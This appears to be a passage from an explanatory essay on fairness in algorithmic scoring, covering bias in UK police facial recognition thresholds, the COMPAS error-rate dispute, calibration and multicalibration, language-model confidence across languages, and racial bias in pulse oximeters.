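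The mix of faces in the gallery also affects the ratio. White people made up a third of the test gallery but 82% of the people in the arrest figures that NPL cites. If the PND resembles those arrests, a search for a White person compares the probe with far more White faces than the test did, and the White false positive rate should rise more than the rates for other groups. The ratio in use is therefore probably well below 140, though it can't be calculated from the test.

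### Is a difference that is not significant equitable?

NPL considers a system equitable if its performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected. The first and third conditions are reasonable. The second is not, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

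In NPL's results, the software found 90.1% of true matches for Black women and 83.0% for Black men at a threshold of 0.9. The *p*-value for that difference is 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a gap of seven percentage points would count as equitable under the second condition. Based on NPL's standard errors, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 14 points. With a few more volunteers, the same gap would probably have been statistically significant, and the software would have counted as inequitable.

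The same issue arises at 0.85, where Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and White women 0.0%. NPL describes the variation at this threshold as too small to be assessed as statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women and 82 White women. If three of the Black women and none of the White women had produced a false positive, an exact test would give a *p*-value of about 0.07. A system that made these errors for one in twenty Black women and no White women could therefore easily show no statistically significant difference in a test of this size.

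As with the repeated celebrity photos in *Saving Face*, having several photos of each volunteer reduces the uncertainty only a little. The 60 Black women account for roughly 590 searches, but NPL's standard error for their false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 is about twice what 590 independent searches would give. NPL deserves credit for reporting standard errors that reflect this and for publishing enough detail for others to check its reasoning.

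A sounder rule would reverse the burden of proof. The tester would first set the largest acceptable gap, say one percentage point, and call the system equitable only if the whole range of plausible gaps is smaller than that. A small test would then make it harder for the system to pass, whereas it makes passing easier under NPL's second condition.

The wording also appears outside this report. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a police summary of an earlier test of software from NEC, says there are settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance".

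### Photo quality and the people police search for

The volunteers' photos were better than much of what police work with. NPL cropped them to head and shoulders at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the pose was generally good. A face on CCTV may be blurred, badly lit or seen from above. NPL warns that scores shift with image quality, so users may need to adjust the threshold. The error rates in the table may therefore not apply to a typical investigation, even if the same groups have higher error rates there.

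NPL also concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect who ends up on the candidate list more than bias in the algorithm does. It took the searches without a true match, applied a threshold of 0.7 and counted the top-ranked wrong candidates by group. With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and White men 4%. When NPL reweighted the probes to match arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. Police arrest many White men and few Black women, so more searches could return the wrong White man.

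This is a fair point about totals, but totals don't measure an individual's risk. In the version weighted by arrests, Black people made up about 10% of arrests but still 25% of the wrong candidates, while White people made up 82% of arrests and 43% of the wrong candidates. Some of that discrepancy arose because only a third of the faces in the test gallery were White. Differences in search rates and error rates also multiply. If police search for one group twice as often as expected for its size, and each search is four times as likely to return a wrong person, members of that group face about eight times the risk.

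The threshold itself increased Black women's share of the errors. With equal numbers of probes from each group and no threshold, Black women were 20% of the wrong top candidates and White men were 13%. At a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 37% and 4%. But only about a third of searches returned a candidate at 0.7, so the threshold also reduced the number of wrong candidates in every group.

### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

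Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported from internal documents that NPL's findings had reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold in response. Its documents record that the change significantly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

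Those two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and NPL's laboratory figures held in practice, with no false positives and 92% of true matches found. If 14% of searches returned a potential match, then about 15% had a true match to find. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of these, and the other 41% of searches with a potential match would have returned only wrong people. On these assumptions, raising the threshold lost true matches in about 1% of searches and removed false ones in 41%, but the police later reversed the decision.

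The police could plausibly reply that real probe images are worse than NPL's, so true matches often score below 0.9 and the higher threshold discarded many of them. Custody photos can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* covers a Scottish review that found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. The forces could have settled this by rerunning old searches in which they later confirmed the person's identity, and counting how many correct matches each threshold would have lost.

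Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, responded to the reversal by asking whether the technology is useful only to police willing to tolerate race and gender bias. For this software, that may well be true, at least in part. If the matches lost at the fairer threshold were mostly correct, that threshold harmed victims of crime. If they were mostly wrong, the forces were defending a setting that mainly added innocent people to the list of matches. In either case, the forces chose whose interests counted for more, and the public had no part in the choice.

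The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, also did not know about the bias until the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister. The Home Office and the NPCC declined to tell Wilding and Boffey what the current threshold is. However, the Home Office's summary puts the share of true matches found at the operational setting at over 99%. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the groups' false positive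 rates differ most. The same summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild because those circumstances probably include normal use.

### Does human review remove the bias?

In their defence, the police say that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each look at a potential match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and find other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey report that, according to NPCC documents, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025.

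Human review surely prevents many mistakes, but it doesn't by itself make the system fair. Suppose that reviewers reject nine out of ten wrong candidates, whatever their group. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate would fall from 5.5% to 0.55% for Black subjects and from 0.04% to 0.004% for White subjects, but the ratio between the groups would not change. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at spotting wrong candidates in the groups for which the software does worst. NPL left human review out of its test, so its report provides no evidence on whether they are. The task is also difficult, because the software has picked the faces that look most like the probe.

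A count of wrongful arrests misses lesser harms, such as questioning an innocent person. The count also depends on police knowing and recording that a face search led to the arrest. In a November 2026 report on these searches, the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, found weaknesses in both the checks and the records. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. A few officers had trusted a match too much and acted inappropriately because of it. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

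*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, adds figures from the inspection. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches (searches of existing images, not live video) in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The article also lists missing records among the findings, so someone could become a suspect with nothing on file to explain why. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, replied that the police were committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use" of the technology and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

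The inspectors' findings undermine the claim that human review reliably corrects the software's errors, though they don't show how often innocent people come under suspicion. When officers treat a match as proof, their review does not reduce the software's bias.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", but gives no error rates. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the government would invest £26 million in the new national system and that police would test it in operation "in the coming months" before any decision on a rollout.

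Newer software may well be better. Cognitec told Biometric Update, for its article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that upgrades since version 5.5 (the current version is 5.9) had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". But the old software had a setting that greatly reduced the bias, and the police abandoned it within a month. The new software's effect on bias will depend on which threshold the police choose, and on whether they get enough leads at that threshold to keep using it.

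### Why ratios and differences disagree

A body that certifies face recognition software needs to measure how unequally the software's errors fall across groups. It could divide one group's false positive rate by another's, or subtract one from the other. In NPL's results, raising the threshold improves one of these measures and worsens the other. The table compares the two measures using the invented groups A and B, whose highest wrong scores averaged 0.62 and 0.70.

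| Threshold | Ratio, Black to White | Gap, Black minus White | Ratio, B to A | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.4 | 39.4 points | 4.6 | 39.1 points |
| 0.75 | 9.9 | 21.3 points | 9.7 | 19.8 points |
| 0.80 | about 140 | 5.5 points | 22 | 5.9 points |
| 0.85 | undefined | 0.6 points | about 50 | 1.0 points |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 makes the software look about 30 times less fair by the ratio and seven times fairer by the gap. The invented groups behave similarly, so the conflict isn't specific to Cognitec's software. It comes from the shape of the bell curve, which falls by a larger fraction with each step away from the average. A high threshold lies further out in A's tail than in B's, so each increase removes a larger fraction of A's remaining errors than of B's, and the ratio keeps growing. But both error rates approach zero, so the gap between them shrinks.

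Both measures can also mislead. A ratio can be huge even when errors are extremely rare. CaraComp attributes to the Federation of American Scientists a finding that a leading algorithm's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This could mean 358 errors per thousand comparisons against one per thousand, or 358 per billion against one per billion, and only the first would be a disaster for most uses. A gap can look negligible even when one group suffers nearly all the errors, and in a system that runs hundreds of thousands of searches a year, a gap of half a percentage point can still affect a lot of people.

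Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 86.9% of true matches for Black subjects and 97.9% for Asian subjects, so it missed 13.1% and 2.1%. The gap is 11 percentage points either way. But the ratio of the match rates is 0.89, which sounds like near parity, while the miss rate is more than six times as high for Black subjects.

A vendor could easily pass a certification rule based on either measure alone without making its software fairer. If the rule limited only the ratio, the vendor could lower the threshold. At 0.6, the invented groups would have false positive rates of 62% and 94%, a ratio of only 1.5. With no threshold, every search for someone outside the gallery would return a wrong person, so the system would appear perfectly fair on both measures, with a ratio of one and a gap of zero. If the rule limited only the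 gap in false positives, the vendor could raise the threshold until the software returned almost nobody, and the missed matches might then fall unevenly across the groups, as they did at 0.9.

*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that the testing company Fime and academic partners also concluded from their research that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. A certificate would be more useful to buyers if it gave both error rates for each group, with margins of error, at the threshold and gallery size they intend to use.

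## Can a calibrated score still treat groups unequally?

Unlike the similarity scores in a police face search, a risk score is supposed to be a probability, so its users can compare it with what later happens. For the lender in the earlier example, let *S* be the score, let *Y* = 1 if the applicant defaults, and let *G* be the applicant's group. The score is calibrated overall if

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s* for every score *s*,

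and calibrated within groups if

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s* for every score *s* and every group *g*.

A score can be calibrated across a whole population without being calibrated within each group. Suppose 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B all get a score of 0.3, and 100 from A and 200 from B later default. The overall default rate is 30%, as predicted, but the rates are 20% for A and 40% for B. The score overstates the risk for group A, yet a check on the whole population would find nothing wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a decision-maker who knows about such a gap has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

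Calibration within groups removes that incentive, but it does not give the groups equal error rates, which were the subject of the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, the investigative news organization ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records from the following two years. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table is calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

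| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be flagged. Among those who did have a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When ProPublica instead flagged only the scores labelled high, the ratio between the false positive rates rose to about three, much as a higher threshold raised the ratios in the police face search.

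Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company relied on the last row of the table. About six in ten flagged people in each group had a new arrest, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the individual scores were also well calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the product, and that defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals see things very differently.

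*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the journalists had built their dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people without a new arrest and the second only among people with one. But it does lower the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, from 61% to about 52% across all defendants if the error rates stay the same.

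The claim that scores meant the same for everyone held for race but not for sex. Among defendants with a high score, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, which Broward County did not use.

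### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two sides' findings were connected. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

1. The group contains *pN* true cases, and the system flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them.
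2. For every true case it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who are not cases. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are four false positives for every six true ones.
3. The number of false positives is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not cases gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends entirely on the base rate. With a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35, the false positive rate is 43% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 19% in a group with a base rate of 30%. If each group has 1,000 people, the system flags 325 of the 500 true cases and about 217 of the 500 others in the first group, and 195 of the 300 true cases and 130 of the 700 others in the second.

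A developer could make the false positive rates equal by letting the false negative rates differ. But Chouldechova calculated that, with a PPV of 59% for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of White defendants would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

This identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions:

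- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out to be true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out not to be cases have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The proof needs little more than one equation. Let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

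(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. When prediction is imperfect, either the equation fails for at least one group, or *x* or *y* differs between them. For instance, if the equation holds for both groups and true cases average a score of 0.6 in each, the others average 0.4 where the base rate is 50% and 0.17 where it is 30%.

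Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any way of assigning risks, including a judge's intuition. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. A calibrated score can still violate the other two conditions if it separates risky from safe people better in one group than in the other.

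### Calibration or equal error rates?

People who put calibration first argue that unequal error rates are often a side effect of honest prediction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly have been better, yet on dry days the forecast chance of rain was 80% in A but 20% in B. Nobody could have picked out the dry days in advance, though A's mayor might complain that the high forecasts on those days hurt tourism.

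Error rates also depend on how risk is spread within a group, even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in group A has a 40% risk, while half of group B has a 20% risk and half has a 60% risk. The score gives each person's risk exactly, and anyone above 50% is flagged. Nobody in A is flagged, so A's false positive rate is zero. Of 100 people in B, 50 are flagged, and 20 of those turn out not to be cases. B has 60 people in all who are not cases, so its false positive rate is 33%. Now suppose police start arresting 60 more members of B who pose almost no risk. The score doesn't flag them, and B's false positive rate halves to 17%. The false positive rate is a poor target because arresting more harmless people lowers it without helping the 20 people who were wrongly flagged.

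Forcing error rates to match across groups can also do harm. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that equalising a genetic test's error rates could mean understating the risk for Ashkenazi patients, who most need an accurate figure.

The case for error rates starts from what happens to people after a decision. Chouldechova considers a court that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds the average for White defendants by

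(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants).

If a flag added a year in jail, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about 2.6 months longer in jail on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. She notes that the harm would become a benefit if flagged people received help instead of punishment.

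Supporters of equal error rates can also reply that base rates partly result from injustice. If past discrimination lowered a community's incomes and so raised its default rate, a calibrated credit score passes that disadvantage on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that some situations call for deliberately correcting it.

Calibration is also a weaker protection than it sounds. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average risk, say 40%, and refuse them all. The score would be perfectly calibrated for that community, even if half its members had a risk of only 10%. In the example above, everyone in Group A may really have a 40% risk, or the lender may have collected too little information to tell its members apart. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a gap in error rates between groups is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the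 score is biased.

The calibration side seems to have the better argument about the score itself. If two people pose the same risk on all the available evidence, giving them different scores to balance group averages is hard to justify to either of them. But a calibrated score doesn't justify the policy built on it. In Chouldechova's formula, the penalty is one of the factors multiplied to give the harm, so a court can reduce the harm by attaching a smaller penalty to a flag, without changing the score. More accurate prediction would also help, because the gap in *x* shrinks as *y* approaches 1. COMPAS had a lot of room for improvement. Given two defendants, it ranked their risks correctly only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

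### What is the score calibrated to?

Everything above assumes that the recorded outcome *Y* measures what matters. If *Y* is a poor proxy, a score can be calibrated within every group and still be badly biased.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualify automatically, and the system refers those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

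Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and by that standard it treated the groups alike. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the sicker Black patients had recorded costs similar to those of healthier White patients.

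Black patients at the hospital averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 in annual costs, while White patients averaged 1.2 and $7,540. That is roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits but almost twice as many emergency visits, which suggests that they had more trouble getting routine care. A developer who checked calibration against cost would have correctly found no problem, but that check would not have tested whether the score was calibrated for illness.

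Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, but this probably means the true gap is larger.

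COMPAS has a similar problem, because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data count many people who reoffend as people who didn't. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk of crime relative to the other's. The base rates of 51% and 39% would be compatible with equal reoffending if Black reoffenders were about 30% more likely than White reoffenders to be arrested. The Broward County data can't show whether they were, and they can't rule out a real difference in reoffending either. Recalibration can't determine whether an outcome measures the same thing in every group, a property called measurement invariance.

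### How multicalibration works

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration because a score can be calibrated for a group overall but miscalibrated for subgroups within it. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For example, the collection might include every combination of four recorded characteristics, none of which has to be legally protected.

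The algorithm starts with any score and corrects it repeatedly:

1. Within each group in the collection, sort people by their current score.
2. For each group and score level, compare the score with the observed frequency of the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, move the score of those people to the observed frequency.
4. Repeat, because a correction for one group can upset the calibration of another that overlaps with it.

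The procedure must end, since every correction reduces the average squared error of the predictions, which can't go below zero.

Consider a lender whose applicants are split equally among young urban, young rural, older urban and older rural people, all of whom get a score of 30%. The score is calibrated for young, older, urban and rural applicants, each of which has a default rate of 30%, but it is wrong for every combination of age and location. Suppose the lender adds just one combination, young rural applicants, to its collection of groups.

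| | Young, city | Young, rural | Older, city | Older, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed default rate | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Initial score | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After correcting young rural applicants | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After correcting young applicants still at 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After correcting rural applicants still at 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| After correcting older applicants still at 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

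The first correction breaks the balance that had hidden the other errors, and the algorithm then finds them one by one. Real data rarely work out this neatly, but the example shows why the choice of groups matters so much, since the algorithm would have made no corrections without the added combination.

The data requirement depends on the number of groups |*C*|, the tolerance *α* and the share *γ* of the population in the smallest group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a sample on the order of

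log|*C*| / (*α*^5.5 × *γ*^1.5)

is enough. Adding groups is cheap because of the logarithm. With 50 yes-or-no characteristics there are about 3.7 million combinations of four, and covering them all takes only about three times as much data as covering 100 groups. Precision is expensive, however. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular dataset may need far less. Small groups remain a problem, as they were for the test sets discussed earlier.

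Computing time is a separate obstacle because the general algorithm has to check every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that finding a miscalibrated group quickly is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. But multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike many other fairness requirements.

Multicalibration leaves two of this section's problems unsolved. The impossibility theorem still applies, so groups with different base rates will generally have different error rates. The method also takes the recorded outcome as the truth, so a multicalibrated version of the hospital algorithm would predict costs very accurately for all sorts of patients and still send too little help to Black patients. And multicalibration can't find qualified people in a group if the data contain nothing that distinguishes them.

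### How well calibrated are language models across groups?

A service can use a language model's confidence in an answer as a risk score, for example by showing a warning or passing the question to a human when confidence is low. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied multicalibration to a score that predicts whether answers from the small model Qwen3-8B are correct. Calibrating by topic did not make the score accurate for every group of answers within a topic. For computer security questions with a score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time. But it was right only 50.0% of the time when its written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning reduced squared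 error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

Differences between languages affect people more directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models in over 100 languages. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages, LLaMA3's error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the others, where the model was mostly underconfident. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in all the exam's languages, including English. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English than in other languages. Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, had the smallest difference, at 1.6 points.

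The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to today's leading systems. A model can also have a low calibration error while getting most answers wrong, if its confidence is low enough. LLaMA3's calibration error was lower in Yoruba (8.2%) than in French (13.9%), but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

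*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds that calibration can be uneven within a language. It covers eight languages and reports severe miscalibration at moderate confidence in German, Hindi and Chinese, although most answers in most languages had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked whether a model's confidence is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a human. That depends on how often a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. Across seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, it was 82% in English and 60% on translations of the same questions into 16 African languages.

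Part of the gap may arise because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, which lowered English accuracy to the level of the African languages, the gap almost vanished, because confidence ranks hard questions badly in English too. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately. The data therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from weak confidence and how much from harder questions, but confidence is unreliable for speakers of these languages in either case.

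Grimbly then recalibrated each model separately for each language, which cut the average calibration error, the usual measure, from 0.43 to about 0.05 in the African languages. Suppose a service lets a model answer the questions in an African language that it is most confident about, as long as its error rate on them doesn't exceed its overall rate in English, and sends the rest to a human. The models could answer 7.6% of the questions before recalibration and 7.5% of the held-out questions after it. The share barely moved because recalibration changed the confidence values but not their order, so the same wrong answers still ranked above the same right ones. Even a perfect ranking would have raised the share only to 51%, because the models got so many of the African-language questions wrong.

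## Whose data set the norm, and who counts as a deviation?

Developers of a reference norm measure a sample of people, estimate the sample's centre and spread, and flag anyone too far from the centre, often by more than two standard deviations. Laboratories do the same for blood tests. The norm shows how unusual a measurement is among the people the developers chose to measure, which may have little to do with whether anything is wrong. It usually comes with no check against outcomes, whereas a lender can eventually compare its risk scores with who defaulted.

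Suppose a test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the reference sample, and flags scores under 70. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share flagged is

Φ((70 − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The table applies this to the reference group and two others, and adds a stricter cut-off and one at the top.

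| | Mean | Standard deviation | Under 70 | Under 55 | Over 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 100 | 15 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Lower-scoring group | 92 | 15 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| More varied group | 100 | 20 | 6.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

The test flags both of the other groups about three times as often as the reference group. Someone who saw only those rates might conclude that both groups score badly, but the more varied group has exactly the same average as the reference group and three times as many people over 130. At the stricter cut-off it even has more people flagged than the lower-scoring group. Moving the cut-off down by eight points, to match the difference in means, would bring the lower-scoring group back to 2.3%. The more varied group has no difference in means to correct. (Whether any group should have its own cut-off is a separate dispute.)

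Adding the missing people to the reference sample helps only a little. If the lower-scoring group made up 10% of the sample, the mean would fall to 99.2 and the standard deviation would rise to 15.2. The cut-off, set two standard deviations below the mean, would drop from 70 to about 69, and the test would still flag 6.1% of the lower-scoring group.

The extra flags may be correct. The group might score lower because more of its members are ill, in which case a lower cut-off would miss the illness. Finding out requires a second measurement that doesn't depend on the norm. Such a measurement exists for blood oxygen, which is why the pulse oximeter is the best-documented case.

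### How a pulse oximeter gets its numbers

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arterial blood is carrying oxygen. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the method. The device shines red and infrared light through the skin. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, and haemoglobin without it absorbs more of the red. Arterial blood pulses and skin does not, so the device compares the pulsing part of each signal with the steady part:

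*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

A calibration curve then converts *R* into a percentage. The divisions should cancel out anything that absorbs a constant amount of light, including melanin, the pigment in skin, but in practice they don't cancel out melanin completely. One possible reason is that the red light covers a range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. Darker skin would then shift the colour of the light that gets through, and the right curve would depend on the skin. An experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, found that pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen.

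A pulse oximeter's calibration curve can't be derived from theory, so manufacturers derive it from measurements on volunteers, and they test the finished device on volunteers too. Healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen, sometimes until their blood oxygen saturation falls to about 70%, while researchers draw arterial blood through a catheter for comparison. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, ten people were enough for this test, and at least two of them or 15%, whichever was larger, had to have dark skin. The FDA took the 15% from census figures on race, not from data on skin tone.

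The device must also keep its typical error, the root mean square difference between its readings and the blood samples, below 3 percentage points. The square of this error is the squared bias plus the squared random scatter, so it is a poor test for bias. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 92%, the device's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and patients are told to seek help at a reading of 94% or less.

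| Average reading | Patients missed | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 92.0% | 16% | 2.0 points |
| 93.0% | 31% | 2.2 points |
| 93.5% | 40% | 2.5 points |

An upward bias of 1.5 points makes a device two and a half times as likely to miss a patient, yet the device still passes. If only 15% of the test readings had that bias, the overall error would be 2.1 points, barely different from that of an unbiased device.

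### Missed low oxygen in Black patients

In occult hypoxaemia, a patient's blood is dangerously low in oxygen but the oximeter reading looks acceptable. A December 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine brought it to wide attention. Among patients with readings of 92% to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors.

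Later studies agree more on the direction of the disparity than on its size. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found at least one such miss in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of white patients among 24,504 people hospitalised with COVID-19. The ratio between Black and white patients is 1.4, compared with more than 3 in the 2020 figures. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that readings on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals were both more biased and less precise for Black patients, meaning that the errors had a different centre and a wider spread. A normal reading was therefore a less reliable guide to the next one for Black patients.

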